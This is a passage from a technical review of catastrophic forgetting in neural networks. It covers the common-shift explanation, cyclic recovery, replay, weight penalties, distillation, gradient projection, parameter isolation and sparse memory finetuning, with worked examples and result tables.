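dhₐ/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

All the old states move in the same direction, a movement Palit and colleagues call the *common shift*. This shift is large when the new answers come from one half, because the errors on all the new facts then push towards that half. If the answers come from both halves, these pushes largely cancel.

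The shift hides a fact without erasing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that for Ann's hometown the model gives Boston a score of 6, the other cities in Boston's half 2, and the cities in the new half 1. The shift adds 7 to every city in the new half, so they score 8 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still scores higher than the other cities in its own half, and removing the 7 makes it the answer again.

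Normalization explains why the shift reverses. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the part of a state that is specific to one fact. After rescaling, their relative strengths are s/√(s² + σ²) and σ/√(s² + σ²). When s grows, the fact's own part gets weaker. With σ = 1, its relative strength falls from 1 when s is 0 to 0.32 when s is 3. Training changes s in whichever direction improves the answers to the new facts:

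ds/dt = α√d · σ · (σ·γ_shared − s·γ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of units in the internal state. γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same for the parts specific to each new fact.

At first γ_shared is positive, because the shift moves predictions towards the correct half. It then falls to about zero, because the shift does not distinguish between answers within that half. γ_own is negative during this time, because the model is confidently wrong about each new person, so weakening the facts' own parts helps and s grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_own becomes positive and the shift obscures useful information, so s shrinks and the old facts become readable again.

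This takes time because the model learns individual facts much more slowly than what they have in common. In the small simulation, with 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common error affects each state with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times the 1/128 weight of a single fact's error on its own state.

The small model shows the full pattern only with all three ingredients. With less shared structure in the keys, or with new answers from both halves, it forgets gradually. Without normalization, it collapses and never recovers.

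### Removing the shift

Palit and colleagues next tested this explanation in the language model trained on invented people. They calculated how the answer scores for the facts about A had changed since training on the new people began, averaged these changes over facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average from the scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse and recovery. The subtraction tests the mechanism but is not a practical repair, because it requires the old facts and their original scores.

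They then used OLMo 2 1B, a language model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. While training it on one of two kinds of new fact, they tracked 422 facts that it had answered correctly. The first kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The second was about real but little-known products and their manufacturers.

With the invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply, recovered and then gradually declined. Using four times as many people made the drop deeper and longer. With the real products, recall of the old facts did not recover. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the clues a product gives about its manufacturer, as when a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared direction keeps helping with the new facts, so training never reverses the shift. The two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and the study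 used only one pretrained model.

Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts in both cases by editing the weights. For each weight matrix, they calculated the total change since training on the new facts began and removed the single strongest direction of that change. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model did when it was equally accurate on the new ones. The edit needs the original weights but no old data.

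### Fast and slow forgetting

The collapse and the erosion happen at different speeds, and a similar difference appears in a setting without individual facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar. Starting from a single symbol, each symbol expands into two more for three or four levels, and each has several permitted expansions. After the models had learned the grammar, the researchers continued training them on sequences that used only half of the expansions.

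The model soon stopped producing the removed expansions, but it still represented them internally as equivalent to the permitted ones. When they appeared earlier in a sequence, it could still use them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after far more training, often orders of magnitude more.

The time until the model stops producing the removed expansions is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until its internal representations decline is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss of representations to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights. Weight decay speeds up this loss, and a penalty that pulls the weights towards their earlier values delays or prevents it. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation between the two losses in a model trained on two languages and then on only one of them.

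If relearning relies on these representations, a model that returns early to the old data should relearn it quickly, even when it appears from its answers to have lost everything. A model that returns later should relearn more slowly, although its measured accuracy may have hardly changed between the two points.

Zhou measured savings for single facts at several points during later training. The lead in accuracy from having learned a fact, measured in log-odds of the correct answer, was lowest after roughly 100 steps, at about 0.4, and rose to between 1.1 and 1.5 after 250 steps without further training on the facts. The extra gain during relearning stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250, so savings did not follow current accuracy in this experiment.

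Zhou also tried to make the model forget the facts completely, to see whether any savings would remain. Overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate nearly eliminated the savings, but it also damaged the model so badly that it could hardly predict ordinary text. The result therefore applies only to partial forgetting.

### Recovery under cyclic training

Some networks improve on an old document before training returns to it. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models on 100 news articles in a fixed order. Each model took ten training steps on one article before moving to the next, and went through the series five times. In the second round, the one-billion-weight model's loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then fell. By the time training returned to the first article, the model had reversed more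 than half of its forgetting.

Yang and colleagues measure this with a recovery score:

recovery score = (L_max − L_before) / (L_max − L_after)

L_after is the loss on an article just after training on it, L_max is the highest loss before the article returns, and L_before is the loss just before training on it again. The score uses the average of each quantity over all the articles. If the loss is 1.0 after training, rises to 3.0 and falls to 1.8 before the article returns, the score is (3.0 − 1.8)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.6.

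The control used the same articles in a new random order each round, except that the first article always came first. In the control, the loss on that article kept rising until the article came up again. Both versions trained on the same articles for the same number of steps, so a general improvement at predicting news articles cannot explain the difference.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 and 410 million weights. Models with random starting weights showed a weaker effect, so it does not require earlier training. It appeared with as few as 10 and as many as 200 articles, and in some image networks. More training steps per article strengthened it, while longer articles and frozen layers weakened it. The table gives the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it, for the second to fifth rounds.

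| Number of weights | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The loss was 19% to 32% lower with the fixed order at every model size. The largest model had the highest loss in both orders, so a higher recovery score does not mean better performance when an article returns.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly. Their simplified model has a slowly changing matrix P, which turns each article into a point, and a quickly changing vector w, which moves to the current article's point. When the next article arrives, training moves that article's point slightly towards w, and therefore towards the previous article's point. After many rounds, the points form a circle in the order of training. As w approaches the last article's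 point, it also approaches the first article's point, so the loss on the first article falls before training returns to it.

Measurements on the language models support this account. Training on one article also lowered the loss on the articles just before and after it, and the weights of the last layer followed a spiral that made one full turn per round. The account does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks. The common shift is not an obvious explanation either, because the old facts in Palit and colleagues' work recovered without any fixed order in the new data, whereas shuffling the articles removed the recovery here.

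The fixed cycle shows that a model can keep information about an article while training on as many as 199 others, and can regain part of its performance on it before the article returns. But the model trained on every article for the same number of steps each time, so the experiment does not measure how many steps the recovery saved.

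## Tests of replay, weight penalties and gradient constraints

Most of the networks described so far had no protection against forgetting. The four kinds of method in this section add protection while keeping a single set of weights for all the data. Each adds a term or constraint about A to the plain training rule, and they differ in what they must store.

### Replay

Replay keeps a buffer M of examples from A and mixes them into the training on B:

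θ ← θ − η · [∇L(θ; B) + β · ∇L(θ; M)]

The number β sets how much the old examples count. When a step on B would raise the loss on A, the gradient from M opposes it. Replay requires storage and extra computation at every step, and it creates a privacy risk if the examples are personal. Generative replay avoids storing data by using a model to imitate A's examples. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, point out that small errors in the imitations can accumulate over a series of tasks and move the weights far from where they started.

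A buffer also protects some examples better than others. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, into two tasks and recorded how early the network learned each image of the first task. After the second task, networks mostly remembered the images they had learned early and forgot those they had learned late. As the buffer grew from 1,000 to 3,000 to 10,000 images, networks also retained images they had learned progressively later, but the order of forgetting stayed the same. Hacohen and Tuytelaars therefore fill the buffer with images learned at medium speed, because the network remembers the easiest ones without replay and tends to forget the hardest even with it.

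Some versions store the old network's outputs along with the examples. DER++, a widely used one, adds a penalty proportional to

‖f_θ(x) − f_old(x)‖²

where f_θ(x) is the list of scores the network now gives to a stored example x and f_old(x) is the list it gave when the example entered the buffer. A label records only the right answer, while the scores also record how plausible the network found each wrong one.

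Stored outputs can be wrong, however. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five versions of a game in a fixed sequence, repeated four times. The networks predicted the long-run reward of each action, and replay penalized any departure from stored predictions. In a game about finding a staircase in a room, the average score on the first version was 0.53 with replay and 0.69 without any protection. Some runs with replay did well and others failed completely. Poole and colleagues suggest that runs that learned the first version badly then held on to their bad predictions. When they refreshed the stored predictions during training and applied the penalty from the start, the score rose to 0.94.

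### Weight penalties

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores no examples. It keeps a copy θ* of the weights after training on A and an importance Fᵢ for each weight. Training on B then minimizes

L(θ; B) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

so that each step also pulls weight i back towards its old value with a force of λ · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*). The importance is the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of A's answers with respect to that weight. A weight that hardly affects the answers on A has a small Fᵢ and can move freely.

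The drawback appears in a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a loss of half the squared error. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1, so training on A moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. If the answers have a noise variance of 1, each weight's importance is the square of its input, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. Task B has the input (2, 1) and the answer 5. The weights (1, 3) solve both tasks.

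The step size is 0.1. Plain training on B halves the error at every step, mostly by raising w₁, which has the larger input. With a penalty of λ = 10, the first step is the same because w₁ is still at its old value, and w₁ rises to 1.6. The penalty then pulls w₁ down with a force of 6 while B pushes it up with a force of 3, so it falls to 1.3. From then on, most of the remaining error has to be reduced by changing w₂, which changes slowly because its input is smaller.

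| | Plain training | Penalty, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the error on B is below 0.1 | 5 | 42 |
| w₁ at that point | 2.16 | 1.02 |
| Error on A at that point | 1.16 | 0.02 |

The penalty almost eliminates forgetting but makes learning B eight times slower. If B's input were (2, 0), no setting of the weights would solve both tasks. The penalized model would settle at w₁ = 1.43 and predict 2.86 for B instead of 5, however long it trained.

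Wang and colleagues describe the same failure in networks. The penalty keeps the weights near the old solution, so the model cannot learn the new task properly if the new solution lies far away. The estimates of each weight's importance are also approximate. The full Fisher information is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is too large for a big network, so EWC usually keeps only the entries for single weights. It then cannot account for how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another.

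### Distillation from the earlier model

*Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) protects the network's answers instead of its weights. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, give its training procedure. Before training on B, the program saves a frozen copy of the network, called the teacher. It runs each batch from B through both the teacher and the network in training and minimizes

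L(θ; B) + λ · T² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ)

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are equal. The program divides the scores by the *temperature* T before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at T = 2, so the network also has to match the teacher's probabilities for the less likely answers.

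The method stores one old network and no data, but it compares the old and new networks only on B's inputs. If these inputs contain few of the features that matter for A, the networks can give the same outputs on all of B and still differ on A. Distillation prevented much less forgetting than replay in Cheng's experiment with handwritten digits. Errors can also pass from one teacher to the next, because the teacher for the third task has already forgotten part of the first.

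### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the direction of each step so that, to a first approximation, it does not harm A. A method called A-GEM computes the gradient g_M on a buffer of old examples. If g_B · g_M is negative, it replaces the gradient for B with

g = g_B − [(g_B · g_M) / (g_M · g_M)] · g_M

In the earlier example of gradient conflict, the gradients were (1, 2) for A and (1, −1) for B. The corrected gradient for B is (1.2, −0.6), which is at right angles to A's. A small descent step with it leaves the loss on A unchanged and still lowers the loss on B, at 90% of the rate of the uncorrected gradient.

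After each task, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores the directions in weight space that change the old outputs, instead of storing examples. It then removes the part of every later gradient that lies along those directions. In the linear model of Evron and colleagues, this prevents forgetting completely, because fitting B can no longer move the weights along A's input. It also slows learning. In the earlier example, a plain step removes a tenth of the error on B, but a projected step removes only sin²α/10 of it, where α is the angle between the tasks.

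| Angle between tasks | Steps to learn B, plain | Steps to learn B, projected |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 22 | 22 |
| 45° | 19 | 39 |
| 10° | 6 | 183 |

Protecting A therefore hinders learning B most when the tasks are nearly alike, because almost every update that helps B also affects A. If B contradicts A on the same input, the projected gradient is zero and the model cannot learn B. Each further task adds directions that updates must avoid. In a deep network, the stored directions also go out of date as the weights change, because each weight's effect on the outputs depends on the other weights.

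### Recent results on image models

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) compared replay methods on networks that learned image classes in ten successive groups and then had to choose among all the classes. Three tests started from a model pretrained on a large image collection and two from random weights. The main replay buffer held 500 images, or 5,120 for TinyImageNet. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

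| Method | CIFAR-100, pretrained | Bird species, pretrained | ImageNet-R, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Replay (ER) | 45.6 | 64.2 | 52.9 | 18.3 | 25.1 |
| ER-ACE | 63.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| DER++ | 57.2 | 68.9 | 58.4 | 36.3 | 29.9 |
| SAGA | 76.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

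The unprotected networks ended at roughly 10% accuracy, the most a network could score if it classified only the last of the ten groups correctly. ER-ACE changes the loss on new images so that it no longer lowers the scores of old classes that are absent from the batch. SAGA, Faber and colleagues' method, combines replay with a penalty on changes in the network's internal activity for stored images. It has the best accuracy on all three pretrained models, but it uses more memory than the competing methods because it keeps an extra snapshot of the buffer after every group. When networks are trained from scratch, ER-ACE and DER++ beat it on both datasets.

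The starting model affects scores as much as the method does. In 2017, Kemker and colleagues trained a small network on all the data at once, using features from an older image model, and reached 62.1% on the same kind of bird classification. Plain replay on a modern pretrained model now exceeds that score, even though it learns the species in sequence.

Wang and colleagues compared EWC with generative replay, using a version of EWC that keeps the strongest direction of the full Fisher matrix instead of a separate importance for each weight. Their image generator learned 500 ImageNet classes in ten groups. Its final FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, was 86.2 with plain training, 77.2 with EWC, 53.4 with replay and 44.5 with both. They also trained a robot controller on ten simulated manipulation skills. Average success was 17.9% with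 plain training, 17.6% with EWC, 85.3% with replay and 88.3% with both. The skills had little in common, and EWC helped only when combined with replay.

### Recent results on language models

Replay also reduces forgetting in language models. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six bodies of text in sequence. When half the training material for each new task came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first task after five further updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. Average recall over all the facts was 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without. Training on everything together would have reached about twice the replay figure. Replay also left less room for new material, which hurt the second task most.

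Many language-model studies report *backward transfer*, the forgetting measure F with its sign reversed, averaged over the earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested plain replay as a baseline on TRACE, a benchmark of eight varied language tasks. The three models trained with plain replay had final average accuracies of 58% to 66% and backward transfer of −3.4 to −5.4 points.

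On some benchmarks there is little forgetting to prevent. *CL²GEC* (2025) tests language models on correcting grammar in Chinese academic writing from ten disciplines, and compares replay, EWC, distillation and two gradient-constraint methods. Training only a small add-on set of weights (a LoRA adapter), without any of these methods, gave a backward transfer of +4.0 points with the disciplines in random order and +3.0 in an order based on meaning. Learning to correct one discipline evidently helps with the others. Qwen2.5-7B consistently did better than LLaMA3-8B as the base model.

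Backward transfer close to zero can mean that a model barely learned each task and so had little to forget. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore also measures accuracy immediately after each task, which would show whether a penalty or projection prevents forgetting by blocking new learning.

### Whether the model knows which task it faces

The methods' rankings depend on whether the model is given a label for the task each example belongs to. In *task-incremental* tests it is, so it only has to choose among that task's classes, often with a separate output layer for each task. In *class-incremental* tests, such as those in the table above, it has no task label and must choose among all the classes it has learned.

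A network might learn cats and dogs in one task and ships and trucks in another. A weight penalty or distillation can preserve its ability to tell cats from dogs, which is all that a task-incremental test requires. A class-incremental test also requires it to tell cats from ships, although the two never appeared together in training. Its scores for the two classes come from separate rounds of training and may not be on the same scale. Of the four kinds of method, only replay regularly puts both classes in the same batch and trains the network to separate them, so replay has its largest advantage in class-incremental tests.

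Faber and colleagues report results for a version of SAGA that protects more directions of the internal activity. Its task-incremental accuracy, measured with the task given, was 97.4% on CIFAR-100, 86.0% on the bird species and 89.0% on ImageNet-R. Its class-incremental accuracy, measured without that information, was 79.5%, 74.8% and 64.3%. Reducing the number of protected directions from 64 to 4 lowered class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points but left task-incremental accuracy unchanged, so the easier task-incremental test can fail to distinguish a stronger method from a weaker one.

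This also limits what older results can show. Kemker and colleagues found in 2017 that the best method for reducing forgetting depended on how new data arrived. One of the five methods they tested, PathNet, gave each task its own output layer and could not run in the class-incremental setting without changes.

### Benchmarks in which earlier data recur

Standard benchmarks show each class only once, which favours replay because the buffer is the only source of old data. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) built streams in which old classes reappear at random. In a stream of 500 stages, each class had a 20% chance of reappearing at every stage after its first. Replay led plain training by about 25 percentage points after 100 stages but only 7 after 500. With plain training, the model at first forgot a class entirely whenever that class was absent,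 but it forgot less as the stream went on.

They also varied how many classes appeared in each stage. Replay's advantage shrank as repetition increased, but most other methods, including A-GEM, needed a lot of repetition to match it. Distillation was the exception, improving accuracy throughout and overtaking replay on TinyImageNet. This is probably because repetition puts old classes in the new data, so the student is compared with the teacher on those classes too. EWC worked best at the weakest penalty tested, and strong penalties lowered its accuracy to that of plain training.

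A 2023 competition tested many of these methods on CIFAR-100 streams of 50 stages. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and also runs the test on a standard 20-stage stream without repetition. All figures are final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Classes appear once | Classes recur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 7.8 |
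| EWC | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Replay, 200 images | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| Winning entry | 24.3 | 62.8 |
| Training on all data at once | 65.1 | 65.1 |

Replay with 2,000 images scored 24 points higher than plain training on streams without repetition and 14 points higher on streams with it. The streams also differ in length, so repetition may not be the only reason the gap shrank. The winning entry, which trained separate networks at each stage and stored no images, scored slightly below replay on streams without repetition and 41 points above it on streams with repetition.

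Recurrence also helps unprotected learners in the game experiments of Poole and colleagues. In the staircase game, a standard learner with EWC scored 0.81 on the first version, averaged over training. An unprotected learner with a better method of estimating rewards scored 0.89, because it reached good performance by the second cycle. Refreshed stored-output replay still scored higher than both, with 0.87 on the two hardest versions against about 0.6 for each of the others.

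Replay keeps its advantage in some tests. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) presented the same stream of handwritten digits in arrangements ranging from regular cycles to single blocks, and the replay method DER++ stayed accurate in all of them. However, DER++ stored 80 images, 8% of the stream, and replayed them at every step, which is close to ordinary training on all the data.

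### Recovery cost and slow adaptation

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy at the end of training or its average along the way, not how many steps a network needs to regain a lost skill. This is true of Faber and colleagues' study, both studies with recurring image classes and the language-model studies. Wang and colleagues did count the steps that performance on the first task took to return to a set level after each switch to a new task. Yoon (2026), in *Neural Subspace Reallocation*, measured recovery when the old data themselves came back, but for methods that store a separate set of small adapters for each task, which the next section covers.

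In the table below, the level is an FID at most 30% above its original value for the image generator, and 90% of the original success rate for the robot controller. Each case had nine switches.

| Method | Image generator: switches with recovery | Robot controller: switches with recovery | Robot controller: longest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | none |
| EWC | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 | none |
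| Generative replay | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8,000 steps |
| Replay with EWC | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 45 steps |

In the image generator, replay ended with much better images than plain training or EWC, but the first task recovered after fewer switches. Wang and colleagues attribute the recoveries under plain training to the content of the tasks, since the first group consisted mostly of animals and several later groups also contained animals. Testing a network that never learned the first group would show how much of the recovery comes from this similarity.

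These figures describe recovery while the model trains on *other* tasks. During that training, replay gives the model imitations of the first task, while plain training and EWC do not. The experiment therefore does not measure how much training a model needs when it returns to earlier data, but it shows that replay can preserve a skill and still take thousands of steps to restore it fully. In the robot controller, adding EWC cut the longest wait for recovery from 8,000 steps to 45, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty keeping the weights near the original solution.

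A penalty can also slow relearning when earlier data returns. If the two-weight model trains on B without protection until it reaches (2.2, 0.6), it answers 2.2 on A instead of 1. The program then adds an EWC penalty to protect B before A returns. B's input of (2, 1) gives importances of 4 and 1. When training on A resumes with λ = 10, w₁ settles at 2.17, so the error on A falls only from 1.20 to 1.17. The weights (1, 3) solve both tasks, and a penalty using the full Fisher table would let the model reach them, because lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 2 leaves the answer on B unchanged. The usual version of EWC penalizes this change because it treats each weight separately.

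A network can also adapt slowly because long training on a series of tasks has reduced its ability to form new features, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Zhu and Jin link this loss to internal activity that collapses into a few directions, leaving the network less able to represent new distinctions.

In two studies with repeated tasks, low forgetting did not guarantee good learning when a task returned. In a game of catching falling fruit, Poole and colleagues found that EWC forgot very little over four cycles but reached a lower peak score than other methods. *NeuMoSync* (2026) brought one task back after every three tasks and measured training accuracy after two passes through its data. The standard methods lost no accuracy from one visit to the next but gained little, while the study's own method, which adjusts how strongly the network can change, kept improving.

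## Tests of giving changed knowledge its own parameters

Replay, weight penalties and gradient projection all protect a single set of weights. Parameter isolation stores different knowledge in different weights, so training on B can leave A's weights unchanged. If the isolation is complete, nothing about A needs relearning, and any drop in performance on returning to A depends on whether the model can select A's weights again. The main forms of isolation differ in which weights they train and how they select the old ones.

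| Form | Weights that training changes | How the model finds the old weights on a return |
|---|---|---|
| New column per task | a new network beside the frozen old ones | a task number |
| Mask per task | weights that earlier tasks do not use, or only the mask | a task number |
| Library of frozen modules | new modules in some layers | a task number, or a test of each old path on labelled examples |
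| Modules selected by the input | the modules that a router assigns to the current input | the router, as long as it still sends similar inputs to the same modules |
| Sparse memory | a few slots that the current text reads unusually often | the same text reads the same slots |

### A column, mask or path for each task

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network, or column, for each task. The old columns stay frozen, and the new one receives their activity as extra input, so it can reuse their features. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato point out in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) that the model's total size grows faster than the number of tasks. If all columns have the same width, the tenth needs about ten times as many weights as the first, because it also connects to the nine earlier columns. The ten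 columns together then have about 55 times as many weights as the first, compared with 10 times for ten separate networks.

A mask, which marks the weights a task uses, needs one bit per weight, or 1/32 of the storage for another copy of a network with 32-bit weights. PackNet removes the weights that a task can do without and reuses them for later tasks. Piggyback leaves a pretrained network unchanged and learns a mask for each task that switches off some of the network's weights. Xue, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory*, note that mask methods usually need to know where one task ends and the next begins.

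With columns or masks, a model loses no performance when it returns to an old task, provided it is given the task's number. A wrong number can ruin performance, as it did for Cheng's hypernetwork.

Veniat and colleagues build each task's network as a path through a library of modules, with one module per layer. When a new task arrives, their program takes four steps:

1. Run the new task's examples through every old path, and test how well the resulting features classify them. Each example gets the label of the examples most similar to it.
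2. Choose the old path that does best.
3. Keep the first few layers of that path and train new modules for the rest, trying every possible cut-off point.
4. Keep the version with the lowest error on held-out examples, and freeze its new modules.

This reduces the search from a million possible paths (six layers with ten modules each) to seven.

They also built a benchmark called CTrL, in which the first task comes back after four unrelated ones. The returning task gets a new number, so the learner has to discover that it has seen the task before. The task returns in one of four forms:

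- with far fewer labelled examples than the first time;
- with far more labelled examples;
- with changed inputs;
- with changed outputs.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023) describes two changed versions of a set of handwritten digits. One has a different background colour, and the other has the same images with shuffled labels.

The benchmark subtracts the accuracy of a network trained only on the last task from the accuracy of one trained on the whole sequence. This is close to a measure of savings, but it lacks the control φ, a learner trained on the tasks in between but not on the first. Veniat and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best existing ones on standard benchmarks and did much better than them on CTrL.

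The method can keep the early layers of an old path and replace the later ones, which is what's needed when only the labels have changed. If only the background colour has changed, the early layers need replacing and the later ones are still useful, but the search never tries that combination. Frozen modules also cannot improve when the old task returns with more data, so the program has to train new ones. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021), which uses the same benchmark, notes that several competing modular methods still need a task number at test time.

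### Sparse updates to a few memory slots

Small adapters, such as LoRA, are another way to give each task its own parameters. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue that adapters add too little capacity to hold much new knowledge. Their method instead trains a tiny part of a large memory at a time.

The language model has 1.3 billion weights. In its middle layer, a table of one million slots replaces the usual feedforward network. Each slot has a *key*, which determines when the model reads the slot, and a *value*, which is the content it reads. The model does four lookups for every token (a word or word fragment). Each lookup finds the 32 keys that best match the model's current state and returns a weighted average of their values.

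A batch of text can read hundreds of thousands of slots, many of which serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the batch reads often and ordinary text reads rarely. It scores slot i by

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · ln[(N + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads the slot, N is the number of background batches and b(i) is how many of those read it. The background consists of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that characterize a document.

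A slot that receives 2% of a batch's reads and appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches scores 0.02 × ln(1001/901) ≈ 0.002. A slot that receives 0.5% of the reads but appears in four background batches scores 0.005 × ln(1001/5) ≈ 0.026, about twelve times as high. Training changes the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model, including all keys.

This design makes the old parameters easy to find because the keys and all the layers below the memory stay frozen. The model reads the same slots for the same text however much it has learned since, and it needs no task number. However, the background counts also stay fixed, so the rule protects knowledge from pretraining but not facts learned later. A new fact can overwrite a slot that an earlier one used.

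Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on general-knowledge questions from NaturalQuestions, using F1, which measures how well the words in an answer match the correct ones. F1 fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts just as well. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with sparse memory changing 10,000 slots per batch. All three methods reached the same score on the new material, and sparse memory again forgot much less.

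The comparison could have favoured the sparse method because its model, which has memory, started with better scores than the ordinary model, and because it used plain gradient descent while the other two methods used AdamW, a variant of Adam. The sparse method still came out ahead when all three used AdamW. When the other two used plain gradient descent, they forgot less but also learned less.

In tests of the memory model, the choice of which slots to train affected forgetting. Training every slot that a batch read produced the same learning but more forgetting. Ranking slots only by how often the batch read them also increased forgetting, and the difference grew when only 50 slots could change. Fine-tuning the whole memory model was much worse than any of these.

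A model also has to recall a fact when someone words it differently. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that all the paraphrases of a fact shared with the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. A question about the cat's name in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169 such slots, and changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

### Adding memory to an existing model

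In 2026, two studies added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model pretrained without them. They also tried a new scoring rule, which compares a slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in the background:

score(i) = p_batch(i) · ln[p_batch(i) / p_background(i)]

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that this rule caused slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF when the model learned trivia facts, but made learning more stable on a second set of questions.

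Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions. They tried replacing three of its feedforward networks with memory, and also keeping those networks and adding memory beside them. To measure forgetting, they tested the model's trivia knowledge and measured its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse.

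| Method | Medical questions, % correct | Trivia, % correct | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Added memory, new rule | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 25.5 | 12.8 |
| Added memory, new rule, trainable strength | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| Memory replacing old layers, new rule | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |

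Here the model learned less with sparse memory than with the other methods. The best low-forgetting version gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With the original TF-IDF rule, the model learned almost nothing. Replacing the old layers was the worst choice, because it discarded the knowledge stored in them and gained only one point.

A method might forget less only because it learns less. That does not seem to be the whole explanation here, because for each point gained on the medical questions, full fine-tuning lost 1.7 points on trivia, LoRA lost 1.4 and added memory with the new rule lost 0.2. But the version with trainable strength, which also learned how much weight to give the memory, lost about 1.0 point per point gained, so its advantage over LoRA on trivia was much smaller. Its perplexity did not rise, however. The differences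 are small for a test of 1,000 questions, where each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The size of the memory may explain some of the gap between the two results. Lin and colleagues' model had a million slots from the start of pretraining, and each step changed 0.05% of them. Gupta and colleagues used 16,384 slots in each of three layers and changed 3% of them per step, so different pieces of knowledge were more likely to share a slot. They also trained the added memory on chat responses before the medical questions, and did not separate the effect of that stage from that of sparse updates.

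### Experts and columns selected by a router

A *mixture of experts* replaces the feedforward network in each layer of a language model with many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. Training on new text therefore mainly changes the experts that process it. All text still passes through the same attention part of the layer, which combines information from different tokens.

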